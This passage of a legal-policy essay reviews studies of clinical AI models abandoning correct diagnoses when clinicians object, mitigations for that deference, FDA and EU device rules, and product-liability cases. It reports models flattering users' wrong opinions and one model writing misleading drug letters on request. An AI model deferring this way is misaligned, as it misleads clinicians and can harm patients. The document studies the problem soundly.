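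In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 800 questions that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had all answered correctly in advance, then applied pressure over three messages. In one version, the user was the hospital's "Chief of Medicine". Xiao, Zhu, Lopez and their colleagues all tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so their results show how much the test affects how often a model gives way.

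| How the user objected | Correct answers GPT-4o dropped | Study |
|---|---|---|
| One physician named a wrong answer | 1.4% | Zhu and colleagues |
| A user repeatedly asked it to check its answer | 16.2% | Xiao and colleagues |
| Three physicians named the same wrong answer | 22.0% | Zhu and colleagues |
| A user with stated authority gave an invented rationale | 38.7% | Zhu and colleagues |
| The "Chief of Medicine" pressed it over three messages | 96.2% | Xiao and colleagues |
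| A clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, with reasons | 97.0% | Lopez and colleagues |

An injured patient and a maker could therefore both quote accurate figures for the same model and disagree completely about how deferential it is. Differences in the difficulty of the questions and in the instructions explain some of the spread. Zhu and colleagues told the model that its primary goal was a correct diagnosis, based on the clinical evidence. The rows with a rationale measure judgment as well as deference, because a model that accepts a bad argument has misjudged it. The 1.4% is the table's nearest match to the calf-pain case, in which one doctor stated one opinion once. But the bare assertions in Lopez and colleagues' experiment were just as simple, and they overturned between a sixth and three quarters of correct diagnoses in the newer models mentioned above.

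### Clinical products and newer models

Nearly all of this evidence concerns general-purpose models. None of these studies measured how often a product sold to clinicians drops a correct diagnosis after a clinician states a wrong one. In ICCN, a newsletter for critical-care staff, the author reports knowing of no deployed clinical tool with documentation of how it behaves when the user's premise is false.

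The nearest test, *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026), gave OpenEvidence 60 short cases from a benchmark of triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. On the same benchmark, the consumer product ChatGPT Health had underrated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies and was susceptible to "social anchoring", the influence of other people's opinions. OpenEvidence's errors tended towards caution, which is reassuring about triage but doesn't show what the product does when its own user disputes a diagnosis.

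A pilot study in Northern California, *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record*, tested AI agents inside a hospital record system. The agents judged whether doctors had been right to order blood cultures, and they tended to side with the care team even when the prompt was neutral. The agents could see what the team had decided, so they may have been deferring to it, or they may have agreed independently.

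A maker's instructions, search tools and display can all change how the underlying model behaves, so the model's deference rate is only a rough guide to the product's. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Furtmann and Gerard (2026) asked models to review passages on research methods and got different verdicts on identical passages depending on whether they used a consumer product or a developer's connection. Claims of authority did not lead the models to give false reassurance about flawed passages in their test. The models' main fault was recommending revisions to sound passages.

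Newer models often do better, though not reliably. In Kim and colleagues' diagnostic cases, GPT-4o kept 38.6% of its answers through four objections and GPT-5 kept 83.3%. In Lopez and colleagues' second experiment, objections backed by arguments overturned 97.0% of GPT-4o's correct diagnoses and 45.7% of GPT-5's. When GPT-5 had time to reason, its figure fell to about 6%. But in Zhu and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5 followed a wrong specialist 14.9% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4o, which did so 16.7% of the time. The most recent models in these medical experiments were Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and developers have since released newer ones.

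A model's settings may matter more than its generation. Geduk and colleagues turned off extended reasoning, as did Manoranjan and colleagues. Narayan and colleagues turned it on and found fairly stable recommendations. Reasoning takes time and money, so a maker may well limit it.

### What reduces deference, and at what cost

Instructions are the easiest remedy, because a maker can add them without retraining the model. Lopez and colleagues either told GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash that the clinician was inexperienced, or added a statement to the clinician's message that began "I am not confident in my reasoning". Without these instructions, the misguided clinician lowered the share of GPT-5 answers that listed the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Each instruction closed that gap, and the models still benefited from an expert's reasoning. Models repeated 24.2% of moderately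 harmful steps in most runs without the instructions, and 1.2% with them. The instructions did not reliably stop GPT-5 from occasionally repeating potentially fatal advice.

The doctor in the calf-pain case felt sure and would not have typed an admission of doubt, so the maker would have to add one automatically. ICCN makes a similar point about an experiment at Mass General Brigham, observing that a remedy users have to type themselves mainly protects people who already suspect they may be wrong. Researchers asked GPT-4o to write letters telling patients that a brand-name drug was unsafe and that they should take the generic version, which is the same drug. It complied 50 times out of 50. After the researchers added two sentences, one allowing it to refuse and one telling it to recall how the two names were related, it refused 47 times out of 50.

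Ping and colleagues put the verified answer in the models' instructions, to imitate a tool that looks up reliable sources. This only reduced how often the models gave in to a user's challenge from 7.8% to 6.3%. Zhu and colleagues got a much larger effect by simply claiming that a guideline supported the model. When told that three physicians disagreed, GPT-4o abandoned 22.0% of its correct answers, but only 0.7% when the message added that a current guideline supported its answer. GPT-4o had no way to check the claim about the guideline, so a false one might have worked just as well.

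More reasoning made GPT-5 harder to mislead but also harder to correct. In Lopez and colleagues' second experiment, GPT-5 without extra reasoning accepted 86.4% of correct challenges to a wrong diagnosis and 45.7% of wrong challenges to a correct one. At the highest reasoning setting, it accepted 26.3% of the correct challenges and about 6% of the wrong ones. If either the doctor or the model is right in each disagreement, these figures imply that GPT-5 ends up with more correct answers without extra reasoning whenever the doctor is right in over 40% of disagreements. A maker could reasonably cite this in defence of a tool that sometimes gives way, although a tool's overall accuracy can obscure how often it defers.

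Training a model to keep its correct answers under pressure can also make it resist valid corrections. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on conversations in which a stronger model had kept its correct answers under pressure. This cut the share of correct answers it dropped by the third message from 98.5% to 0.2%. Training it only on the stronger model's correct reasoning, without the pressure, helped very little. But the trained model accepted valid evidence against a wrong first answer only 59.7% of the time. Two other training methods raised that figure to 78.4% and 98.0% but left the model less steady overall.

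General medical training also seems to help. Manoranjan and colleagues compared Gemma-3-27B with MedGemma-27B, a medical version of the same model. When the patient insisted on a close alternative, MedGemma changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations, compared with 79.2% for Gemma. MedGemma still adopted the invented disease about a quarter of the time.

A maker can also run the same question many times and keep only the recommendations that appear in most of the answers. Lopez and colleagues found that with twenty runs, models repeated 5.3% of potentially fatal advice, down from 32.1%, but the method also removed about a fifth of an expert's helpful suggestions. The method works only on errors that a model makes inconsistently, and GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps in most of its runs.

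The simplest safeguard is to hide the clinician's view until the tool has answered. Lopez and colleagues recommend this for models that conform easily, but they did not test it as a routine practice. Their comparison of answers with and without the clinician's input suggests that hiding a misguided clinician's reasoning would have avoided the average loss of 5.4 points, but hiding an expert's would have given up the gain of 20.4 points.

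Answering first also protects only the model's first answer, which in the calf-pain case was already right. Ping and colleagues measured the higher rate when they challenged an answer the model had already given, and many of the other experiments described here also began with the model's answer.

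## When decision support is a medical device

Software must legally be a device before the FDA can require its maker to show that it is safe. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines devices by their purpose, which includes diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A tool that lists the likely causes of a swollen calf would fit that definition. In December 2016, however, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed several kinds of software from the definition, including some decision support.

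Under section 520(o)(1)(E), a software function qualifies as non-device CDS only if it meets four criteria; otherwise, it remains a device. The test applies to each function separately, so one product can contain both exempt functions and device functions. The FDA can regulate only the device functions, though it may consider how the exempt ones affect them.

### The calf-pain tool under the four criteria

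**Inputs.** The function must not be intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor. A function that analyses an ultrasound scan is therefore a device. The calf-pain tool meets this criterion because the doctor typed in words. It would still meet it if those words included an ultrasound result, since the FDA counts a written radiology report as medical information.

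**Medical information.** The function must be intended to display, analyse or print medical information, about the patient or in general. The patient's age, symptoms and recent flight qualify. The doctor's remark that this is surely a strain probably does too. The FDA describes patient information as the kind clinicians generally share in a clinical conversation, as long as accepted sources support its relevance to care. Doctors routinely tell each other what they suspect. This criterion does not limit how much weight the software may give the remark.

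The general information is a bigger problem for a language model. The FDA has in mind guidelines, peer-reviewed studies and other material similarly verified as accurate and "not omitting material information". If a tool retrieves current guidelines, its developer can point to them. Showing that the information meets the FDA's standard would be harder if the tool answers from what its model learned in training.

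The function must be intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Software that advises patients does not meet this criterion. The FDA also reads it as excluding software that gives a specific diagnosis or directive, or that is meant to replace or direct the professional's judgment. The tool's first reply was a ranked list of possible causes with a suggested scan, and the FDA expressly accepts prioritised lists. The second reply, which settled on a strain and left out the scan, is closer to a specific diagnosis.

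The function must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them. The FDA recommends that makers state the product's purpose and intended users, list the inputs it needs, explain in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and have the software flag missing or unexpected patient data. Makers may use other methods that achieve the same end.

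Software for time-critical decisions fails this last criterion, because a clinician in a hurry can't review anything properly. The FDA gives the example of software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours. But an official added at a March town hall for industry, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that a 24-hour prediction does not always fail. The calf-pain tool probably meets the criterion, because although the patient needed a scan that day, an ordinary appointment leaves a few minutes to read a guideline.

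The official at the town hall also said that a function built on a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. So a calf-pain tool that cites good sources and explains its ranking could plausibly qualify as non-device CDS, at least if its first reply is typical.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The criteria are set by statute and haven't changed since 2016. The FDA explains how it interprets them in guidance, which is not binding but helps makers predict what the agency is likely to do. It issued final guidance in September 2022 and replaced it on 6 January 2026. According to the FDA's revision history, the current version, dated 29 January 2026, only deletes a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

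Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a commentary on a food and drug law blog, compared the 2022 and 2026 texts criterion by criterion. The main differences are these:

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Software that gives one recommendation instead of a list | A device | Still a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
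| Risk scores for a disease | A specific diagnostic output, so a device | Enforcement discretion in several examples |
| Explaining the algorithm | Extensive disclosure | A summary with as much detail as suits the user, and the most decision-relevant information first |
| Automation bias | Discussed under the third criterion | Discussed under the fourth criterion |

Under the first change, software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third criterion and remains a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules against it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's note, goes further than the FDA's text and describes such software as potentially non-device. The difference has little effect on a maker today, but as Gonzalez and Newberger point out, the FDA can withdraw its discretion later. Device status can also affect a patient's lawsuit.

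The FDA's closest example to the calf-pain tool is software that produces a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The FDA extends enforcement discretion to this software even if it sometimes names a single diagnosis, provided the alternatives are "highly improbable". In the calf-pain case, a clot was not highly improbable, even allowing for the doctor's confidence. A tool that cuts the list to one diagnosis in such a case because the doctor insisted on it therefore falls outside the FDA's policy.

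This seems a promising way to bring deference within the existing guidance without a new theory of what the exemption is for, but it has two weaknesses. "Most likely a strain" arguably leaves room for other diagnoses, so the maker could call it a very short ranked list. The FDA also assesses what a function is intended to do, and a few bad replies might not change that. Covington, another law firm, notes that the agency never explained how a developer should decide when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate", so nobody knows how often a tool could narrow its answer wrongly and still benefit from the policy.

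The FDA kept its discussion of automation bias but moved it, and now treats over-reliance as a reason to doubt that a clinician can independently review a recommendation. It also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. Cooley finds the evidence thin, since the FDA still cites a single 2004 aeronautics paper. Gonzalez and Newberger think the related changes on automation and urgency make no practical difference, because software that failed the third criterion was already a device. For a tool that defers to its user, the move at least puts the FDA's concern about over-reliance next to the requirement for independent review, which deference seems to undermine.

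### Reviewing one's own opinion

The argument that the exemption doesn't suit a deferring tool runs as follows:

1. Congress exempted decision support on the assumption that a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation and doesn't have to take the software's word for it.
2. The review protects patients because the clinician and the software assess the case separately, so an error by one of them can show up as a disagreement.
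3. The danger the FDA has in mind is automation bias, in which the clinician relies too much on the software.
4. A deferring tool takes its conclusion from the clinician.
5. A clinician who reviews that conclusion is comparing their own opinion with itself, and will find no disagreement even if the opinion is wrong.

If all this is right, the safeguard fails when the patient most needs it. The doctor in the calf-pain case could have reviewed the second reply as carefully as the FDA would like and found that it matched their own judgment.

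The argument depends mostly on the claim about separate assessments, which is also the hardest to find in the statute. Congress required that the professional be able to review the basis of a recommendation, but not that the software be able to catch the professional's mistakes. Much of the software that the FDA treats as potentially exempt could not catch them anyway. For example, a function that displays reference information about a disease does not assess the patient, and nobody thinks this makes it a device.

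A maker therefore has a strong reply. The doctor could still read the sources and examine the patient's leg, and did not rely primarily on the software, having rejected its first answer outright. Congress wanted clinicians to decide for themselves, as this doctor did. On this view, a tool that changes its answer to match the doctor's threatens professional judgment less than one that keeps to its first answer, and the patient's complaint is about the doctor's judgment.

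That argument is convincing about the doctor's reliance but less so about the "basis" of the recommendation. Only the doctor's stated opinion changed between the tool's first reply and its second. If the tool supported its second reply with articles about muscle strains, the doctor could have read every one without learning why the answer had changed. The articles would be accurate, but they would not be the reason the tool now ranked a strain first.

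One of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, supports this reading. The software is a device because it fails the fourth criterion. One reason it fails is that the professional can't tell which information it considered or "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". In the calf-pain case, the key variable was the doctor's own remark. The doctor knew about the remark but couldn't tell that it had determined the tool's answer. They could easily have thought that the tool had reassessed the findings and changed its answer to a strain because of them.

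A tool could meet this objection by disclosing that it now ranks a strain higher only because the doctor is confident of it, and that the findings still warrant a scan. The doctor could then review the real basis for the answer, and the tool would hardly be deferring any more.

### The radiologist's report

Another of the FDA's examples tests the argument because its software depends heavily on what a clinician has already concluded. The software takes a radiologist's written findings about an image and drafts a summary for the patient's report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. A professional then reviews, revises and finalises the draft. The FDA extends enforcement discretion to this software but would regulate it if it also analysed the image.

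Suppose the radiologist overlooks a small fracture and writes that the bones are intact. The software can't analyse the image, so it will draft a report that recommends treating a sprain. If the radiologist checks the draft against their own findings, the two will match. A version that analysed the image might have detected the fracture, but its maker would first have to meet medical device rules.

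At the town hall, the FDA official said that this software meets every criterion except the third. The agency therefore thinks it meets the fourth, even though the reviewer may be the person whose error the software repeats. The FDA evidently accepts that the software's conclusion can depend somewhat on the clinician's, which counts against the idea that such dependence always makes a review worthless.

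The analogy with deference is imperfect, though. The drafting software openly works from the radiologist's findings, so nobody would mistake its draft for a second reading of the image. Unlike the calf-pain tool, which the doctor was using as a check, it also had no better answer to discard. A maker could cite the radiology example to show that repeating a clinician's error doesn't by itself make software fail the fourth criterion, but the example is much weaker support for a tool that presents the clinician's opinion as its own assessment.

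### Whether deference could cost a tool its exemption

Even if a tool's deference to its user defeats the point of independent review, the wording of the statute favours the maker, because the fourth criterion depends on whether the function is *intended* to enable that review. A maker that provides sources, explanations and a notice telling clinicians to use their own judgment will say that it intended to enable independent review, and that the deference was an unintended result of training.

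The FDA does not have to accept a maker's stated intentions for a product. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), a Petrie-Flom Center post by two Harvard students, explains that the agency can infer intended use from a product's design, how it is distributed and what the maker knows about how customers use it. The post applies this to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI says is not intended for diagnosis, and argues that a chatbot without safeguards against diagnostic use is in effect designed for diagnosis.

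The same reasoning could apply to a deferring tool, but less easily. Suppose a maker's own tests show that its tool often drops correct diagnoses when doctors object, and the maker sells it unchanged, with nothing on the screen to explain why an answer changed. The FDA could argue that the design doesn't enable independent review and that the maker knows it. The maker would answer that knowing about a flaw is different from intending it, and most people would agree. The students' argument is about what a product is for, whereas deference is a flaw in how the product does its job.

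In practice, the FDA relies somewhat less on intention than the statute's wording suggests. According to its guidance, some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion, and at the town hall the official said the agency may ask for information about such testing if it has doubts. A usability test could show whether doctors can tell that a recommendation changed because of their own opinion. If most couldn't, it would be harder for the maker to claim that the function enables independent review.

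Deference alone probably doesn't make a tool fail the fourth criterion as the FDA now reads it. If the tool hides its deference from the clinician, the FDA could reasonably argue that it fails, though the agency hasn't made that argument in its guidance or examples.

Section 520(o)(3) of the statute also provides a way around the dispute about the fourth criterion. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, who oversees the FDA, can bring an exempt software function back into the device definition after finding that its use is "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The Secretary must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be if the function did not perform as intended, how far it is meant to support clinical judgment, whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of its advice, and who will use it and where. The Secretary must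 also publish the evidence with a proposed order and allow at least 30 days for comment. An unintended tendency to abandon correct diagnoses fits the first consideration well, but supporting a finding would be difficult because so little of the evidence concerns the products that clinicians buy.

### Software without a fixed function

The four criteria work best for software that does the same kind of thing each time. A drug-interaction alert has one function, which its maker can describe in a sentence. A language model can offer a list of options in one reply and an instruction in the next.

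Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether instructions could keep a model within the exemption, in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*. They told GPT-4 and Llama-3 that each was a decision-support tool in an outpatient office and that the FDA had not authorised it. Each model must therefore support a professional's judgment without replacing or directing it, they said, and in particular must not give specific directives in urgent situations. They then asked for advice about preventive care and an emergency, in five medical settings, and repeated each set of requests five times.

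In the end, both models followed the rules on preventive care. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave a specific diagnosis or treatment every time and Llama-3 did so 52% of the time. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance did not change the overall rates. The researchers also tried a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do, but the models had usually given a specific diagnosis or treatment without it.

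The advice was clinically appropriate throughout, and in a cardiac arrest most people would rather have a directive than a list of options. Weissman and colleagues measured whether the output resembled a device's, regardless of what the makers intended, so the results do not show that either model was legally a device. They used 2024 models and the 2022 guidance. The 2026 changes would probably make little difference to the emergency results, because the FDA's new enforcement discretion doesn't cover time-critical decisions.

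The study is relevant to deference because it shows that a maker can describe a function correctly and still not control what the model does in a particular conversation. In Weissman and colleagues' test, the models switched from general support to specific direction when presented with an emergency, much as the tool in the calf-pain case switched from a list of options to a single diagnosis when a doctor objected. The researchers suggest that the FDA may need a way to authorise "generalized" decision support that isn't tied to one medical use, though they acknowledge that nobody knows how best to assess the safety of something so broad.

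### Reactions to the 2026 guidance

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the new guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Commentators disagree about how much it changed. Sumant Ranji, who directs a centre on diagnosis at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks the agency significantly relaxed its oversight (*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*). Covington sees no fundamental deregulatory shift, since the FDA kept most of its existing policies. It also notes that, despite Makary's announcement, the guidance doesn't address AI or explain how the criteria apply to chatbots for clinicians.

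Goodman and Morgan (2026) are more worried in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*. Both were among the researchers who warned in 2024 about slanted summaries of patients' records. They expect many generative tools that would probably have needed FDA approval under the old policy to reach clinics without it. They want clinical AI to be less confident and quicker to admit uncertainty, and they note that developers can train for these qualities but may lack incentives to do so without pressure from regulators. Presumably developers can also train tools to be less deferential but may lack incentives to do so, especially if doctors like tools that agree with them.

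Goodman and Morgan also argue that explaining and tracing an AI's output is not enough. Researchers still need to find out how much information clinicians should get and in what form, such as a long list of possible diagnoses or only the most likely ones. For the patient with the swollen calf, this could affect whether the tool still lists a clot after the doctor has dismissed it.

Gonzalez and Newberger object that the FDA made more than minor changes to its policy without first asking for public comment, which they call unusual. They agree that the agency had been too cautious about low-risk software. But they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, because software that gives doctors risk scores or likely diagnoses can harm patients if nobody has properly validated it.

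### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also defines devices by the purpose their manufacturer intends, and it covers software for diagnosing individual patients. It has no equivalent of the American exemption for recommendations that a clinician can independently review. A European maker therefore couldn't exempt the calf-pain tool from device law by showing its sources, and the argument about doctors reviewing their own opinions wouldn't affect whether the tool was a device.

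The main question in Europe is how strictly to regulate the software. Rule 11 of the EU's 2017 regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. The software moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Read literally, the rule puts the calf-pain tool in class III, since a missed clot can kill. A maker might argue for a lower class because the tool only informs a doctor, who makes the decision. For all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before the maker can sell it.

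That assessment does not guarantee that anyone checks for deference. The regulation requires a manufacturer to identify, estimate, reduce and monitor the risks of its device. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that this approach poorly suits a general-purpose model adapted to a medical task, because the model keeps its general capabilities. Deference illustrates the problem, because how often a model defers depends so much on the wording of the user's objection that a manufacturer would struggle to give a single estimate of the risk.

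The second European law is the AI Act, which imposes extra duties, including testing, on high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The Medical Device Regulation is one of those laws, and it requires outside assessment of diagnostic tools in class IIa or above, so these tools are high-risk.

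These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). The rules for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education apply earlier, from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same two start dates from the amended Article 113, and the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), also shows that the act is expected to take full effect in 2028.

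The European Parliament's summary of its position on the amendments also mentions a narrower definition of "safety component". The narrower definition probably won't help the maker of a diagnostic tool, because the tool is the medical device itself, not a component of one.

Defining medical devices by their intended purpose leaves a gap in both the United States and Europe. Weissman and colleagues explain that the FDA does not regulate most general-purpose chatbots because they carry a notice that they are not for medical advice. A European manufacturer can make a similar statement about its product's purpose. If the doctor in the calf-pain case had typed the same findings into an ordinary chatbot and received the same two replies, the patient would have suffered the same injuries, but the software might not have been a medical device in either place.

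## When software is a product a patient can sue over

The patient in the calf-pain case can sue the maker whether or not the tool is a medical device. But the maker can try to end the case before a court considers whether the tool was defective. It can argue that the tool isn't a "product", that federal law displaces her claim, that the tool's replies are protected speech, or that its terms of use exclude liability.

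Whether software counts as a product affects what a patient must prove. Evans and Pasquale, in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, explain that the seller of a service is liable only for negligence or malpractice, while the seller of a product also faces strict liability. The difference is smaller for design claims, because many courts apply a standard close to negligence. A ruling that the tool's output is mere information is a bigger risk for the patient than a ruling that the software is a service, because it can defeat a negligence claim too.

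### Product, service or information

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential treatise that doesn't bind courts, defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Services don't count, but other things, such as electricity, do if they are distributed and used similarly enough to tangible goods.

Software isn't tangible, so the patient has to argue by analogy that it is a product. According to Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023), most American decisions up to then suggested that intangible items such as computerised information are not products, though the firm thought the debate was far from settled.

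The calf-pain tool is hard to classify as a service. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) traces the exemption for services to judges' reluctance to hold professionals such as doctors, accountants and architects strictly liable for their advice. One California court she quotes described a service as "no more than direct human action or human performance". Nobody at the company that made the tool read the patient's findings or wrote the reply about a strain. The company could argue that its tool does the job of a consulting colleague. But it sells the same tool, which behaves the same way, to every customer, and courts created strict liability in response to that kind of mass production.

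Sharkey proposes that courts stop asking whether a thing is tangible and allow product claims over anything that exposes society to grave, widespread harm. Her test would probably cover a tool that hundreds of thousands of clinicians consult. But a judge would have to estimate how dangerous the tool is before deciding whether the law on dangerous products applies, which seems backwards.

In two older decisions, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit distinguished products from information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which wild ones to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, even though the printed volume is. The negligence claim also failed, because a publisher has no general duty to check that its authors are right.

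*Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981) concerned a chart of the landing approach to Las Vegas and a fatal plane crash. The chart's numbers were correct, but its two drawings of the approach, one from above and one from the side, appeared to be on the same scale when one covered fifteen miles and the other three. The court treated the chart as a defective product. In *Winter*, the same court distinguished the chart from the mushroom book by comparing the chart to a compass and the book to one about how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

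A tool that gave every doctor the same mistaken paragraph about calf strains would resemble the mushroom book. But the patient's complaint is that the tool changed its ranking when the doctor typed an opinion, and a book's text doesn't change when its reader disagrees. She could compare the tool to a compass whose needle drifts towards the direction its owner is already walking. The maker would answer that a compass gives a reading, while its tool, like a textbook, gave a trained professional sentences to evaluate.

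### *Garcia* and the cases after it

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a federal district court in Florida applied the distinction to a language model. Megan Garcia had sued the developer of Character A.I., an app for chatting with invented characters, after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. The defendants argued that the app was a service. Florida follows an older Restatement that gives examples of products, such as a car and a chair, but doesn't define the term. The judge therefore looked at other decisions and found courts split over whether virtual platforms are products. In a case where someone hit by a Lyft driver blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver, a Florida trial court had held that the app was a product. That claim arose from a defect in the app rather than from any idea it conveyed.

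Garcia's complaint mixed the two. She objected to what the characters had said about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app didn't check users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. The judge held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

Deference falls somewhere between the two groups of complaints in *Garcia*. It shows up only in the tool's replies, whereas an age check has nothing to do with what a chatbot says. But the patient can describe the fault without quoting any reply. "The tool said it was a strain" is a complaint about content, while "The tool drops correct diagnoses when doctors object" describes a behaviour that a tester can measure across many illnesses and that the maker can change through training and instructions.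 The second looks much more like a design claim, and a careful lawyer would plead it that way. The maker would say that both complaints are the same, since only the sentence about a strain could have misled the doctor. The patient could reply that the judge in *Garcia* accepted that harmful conversations could result from design choices.

The ruling's authority is limited because, at that early stage, the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the court refused the defendants' request for an early appeal. The following January, Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families, so an appeals court may never review the reasoning. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* warned at the time of the ruling that intermediate wins like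 this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

Later developments are mixed. A California state judge had held in 2023 that social media platforms are not products but had let negligence claims proceed, and in March 2026 a jury found the companies behind Instagram and YouTube negligent in how they designed and ran those platforms. A patient may therefore still get a negligence claim to a jury even if a court decides that the software isn't a product. In February 2026, California's courts coordinated a group of suits against OpenAI as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". McWaters and Stubblefield take this as a sign that courts are receptive, but the title of a proceeding doesn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI, which still says it isn't, made that argument when it asked a Florida federal court to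 dismiss three suits over a mass shooting.

One of the California suits has medical facts close to those of the calf-pain case. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* summarises *Winters v. OpenAI*, which a pastor filed in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT-4o told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and repeatedly assured him that symptoms including groin tenderness were not serious. He then had a massive pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. His eight claims include defective design, under both strict liability and negligence. A ruling on whether the chatbot was a product would directly help or hurt the calf-pain patient's case, although Winters used the software himself rather than through a doctor.

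### *Lowe v. Cerner*

The closest case in which a clinician used the software involves an ordering system, not a language model. In April 2016 a surgeon at a Virginia hospital removed the gall bladder of Michael Taylor, who was 25 and had sleep apnoea. She wanted staff to monitor his blood oxygen continuously from that afternoon, and entered the order in Cerner's software at 4:34 p.m.

In *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation*, Judge Keenan (2022) describes what happened next. The surgeon picked "daily" and "once" from two menus. Choosing "once" triggered a start time of 10 a.m. the next day, which the hospital had set to suit its pharmacy, but the order screen still showed 4:34 p.m. Cerner had built that display into the software, and the hospital couldn't change it. The real start time appeared in the last of 30 orders on a final list. The surgeon could approve them all without scrolling down,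 and she did. At about 10:30 the next morning she found Taylor unresponsive. He had suffered permanent brain damage.

Taylor's grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer and sued Cerner for $50 million. The judge ruled for Cerner without a trial. In November 2022 a panel of the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed that decision two to one and sent her design and warning claims back for trial.

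The majority held that a jury could find two design defects, the misleading start time and the approval of unread orders. Lowe's experts had identified published usability standards for health-record software and explained how Cerner's product fell short of them. The software had a government certificate for "safety-enhanced design", but a plaintiff in Virginia can prove a defect by showing that a product fails any one of three tests: government standards, industry standards or what users reasonably expect. Lowe did not have to rule out the mistakes of the surgeon and nurses as causes, because an injury can have more than one legal cause. On the warning claim, the majority pointed to a 2009 complaint in which a doctor told Cerner that its software had pushed a patient's medication to the next day.

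Judge Wilkinson dissented. He wrote that hospital staff had placed orders through the system for six years without mishap. In Taylor's case, he wrote, staff also missed a scheduled check of his vital signs and failed to act on a second order, from the anaesthetist, for the same monitoring. He doubted that a correct order from the surgeon would have changed anything. He also worried that suits like this one would discourage companies from developing software that makes care safer.

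In *Lowe*, as in the calf-pain case, the correct information was on the screen and a trained professional passed over it. That didn't end the case against the software company, which helps the calf-pain patient. But Cerner's software departed from what the surgeon wanted without her noticing, while the calf-pain tool went along with what the doctor said. Jurors may find it easier to blame software for overriding a doctor than for agreeing with one.

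The decision also leaves open whether the software was a product. Boranian (2022), a commentator on drug and device litigation, noticed that nobody in the case seemed to have asked, perhaps because Virginia doesn't allow strict product liability. All the claims were for negligence. The opinion is also unpublished, so it isn't binding precedent in the Fourth Circuit.

### How federal review can block a state lawsuit

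Under preemption, federal law displaces conflicting state law. Congress wrote an express preemption rule for medical devices in 1976. It bars states from imposing requirements related to a device's safety or effectiveness that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A jury verdict can impose such a requirement, because a company that loses a design case has to change the design or risk losing again. How much protection a maker gets depends on how the FDA reviewed the device.

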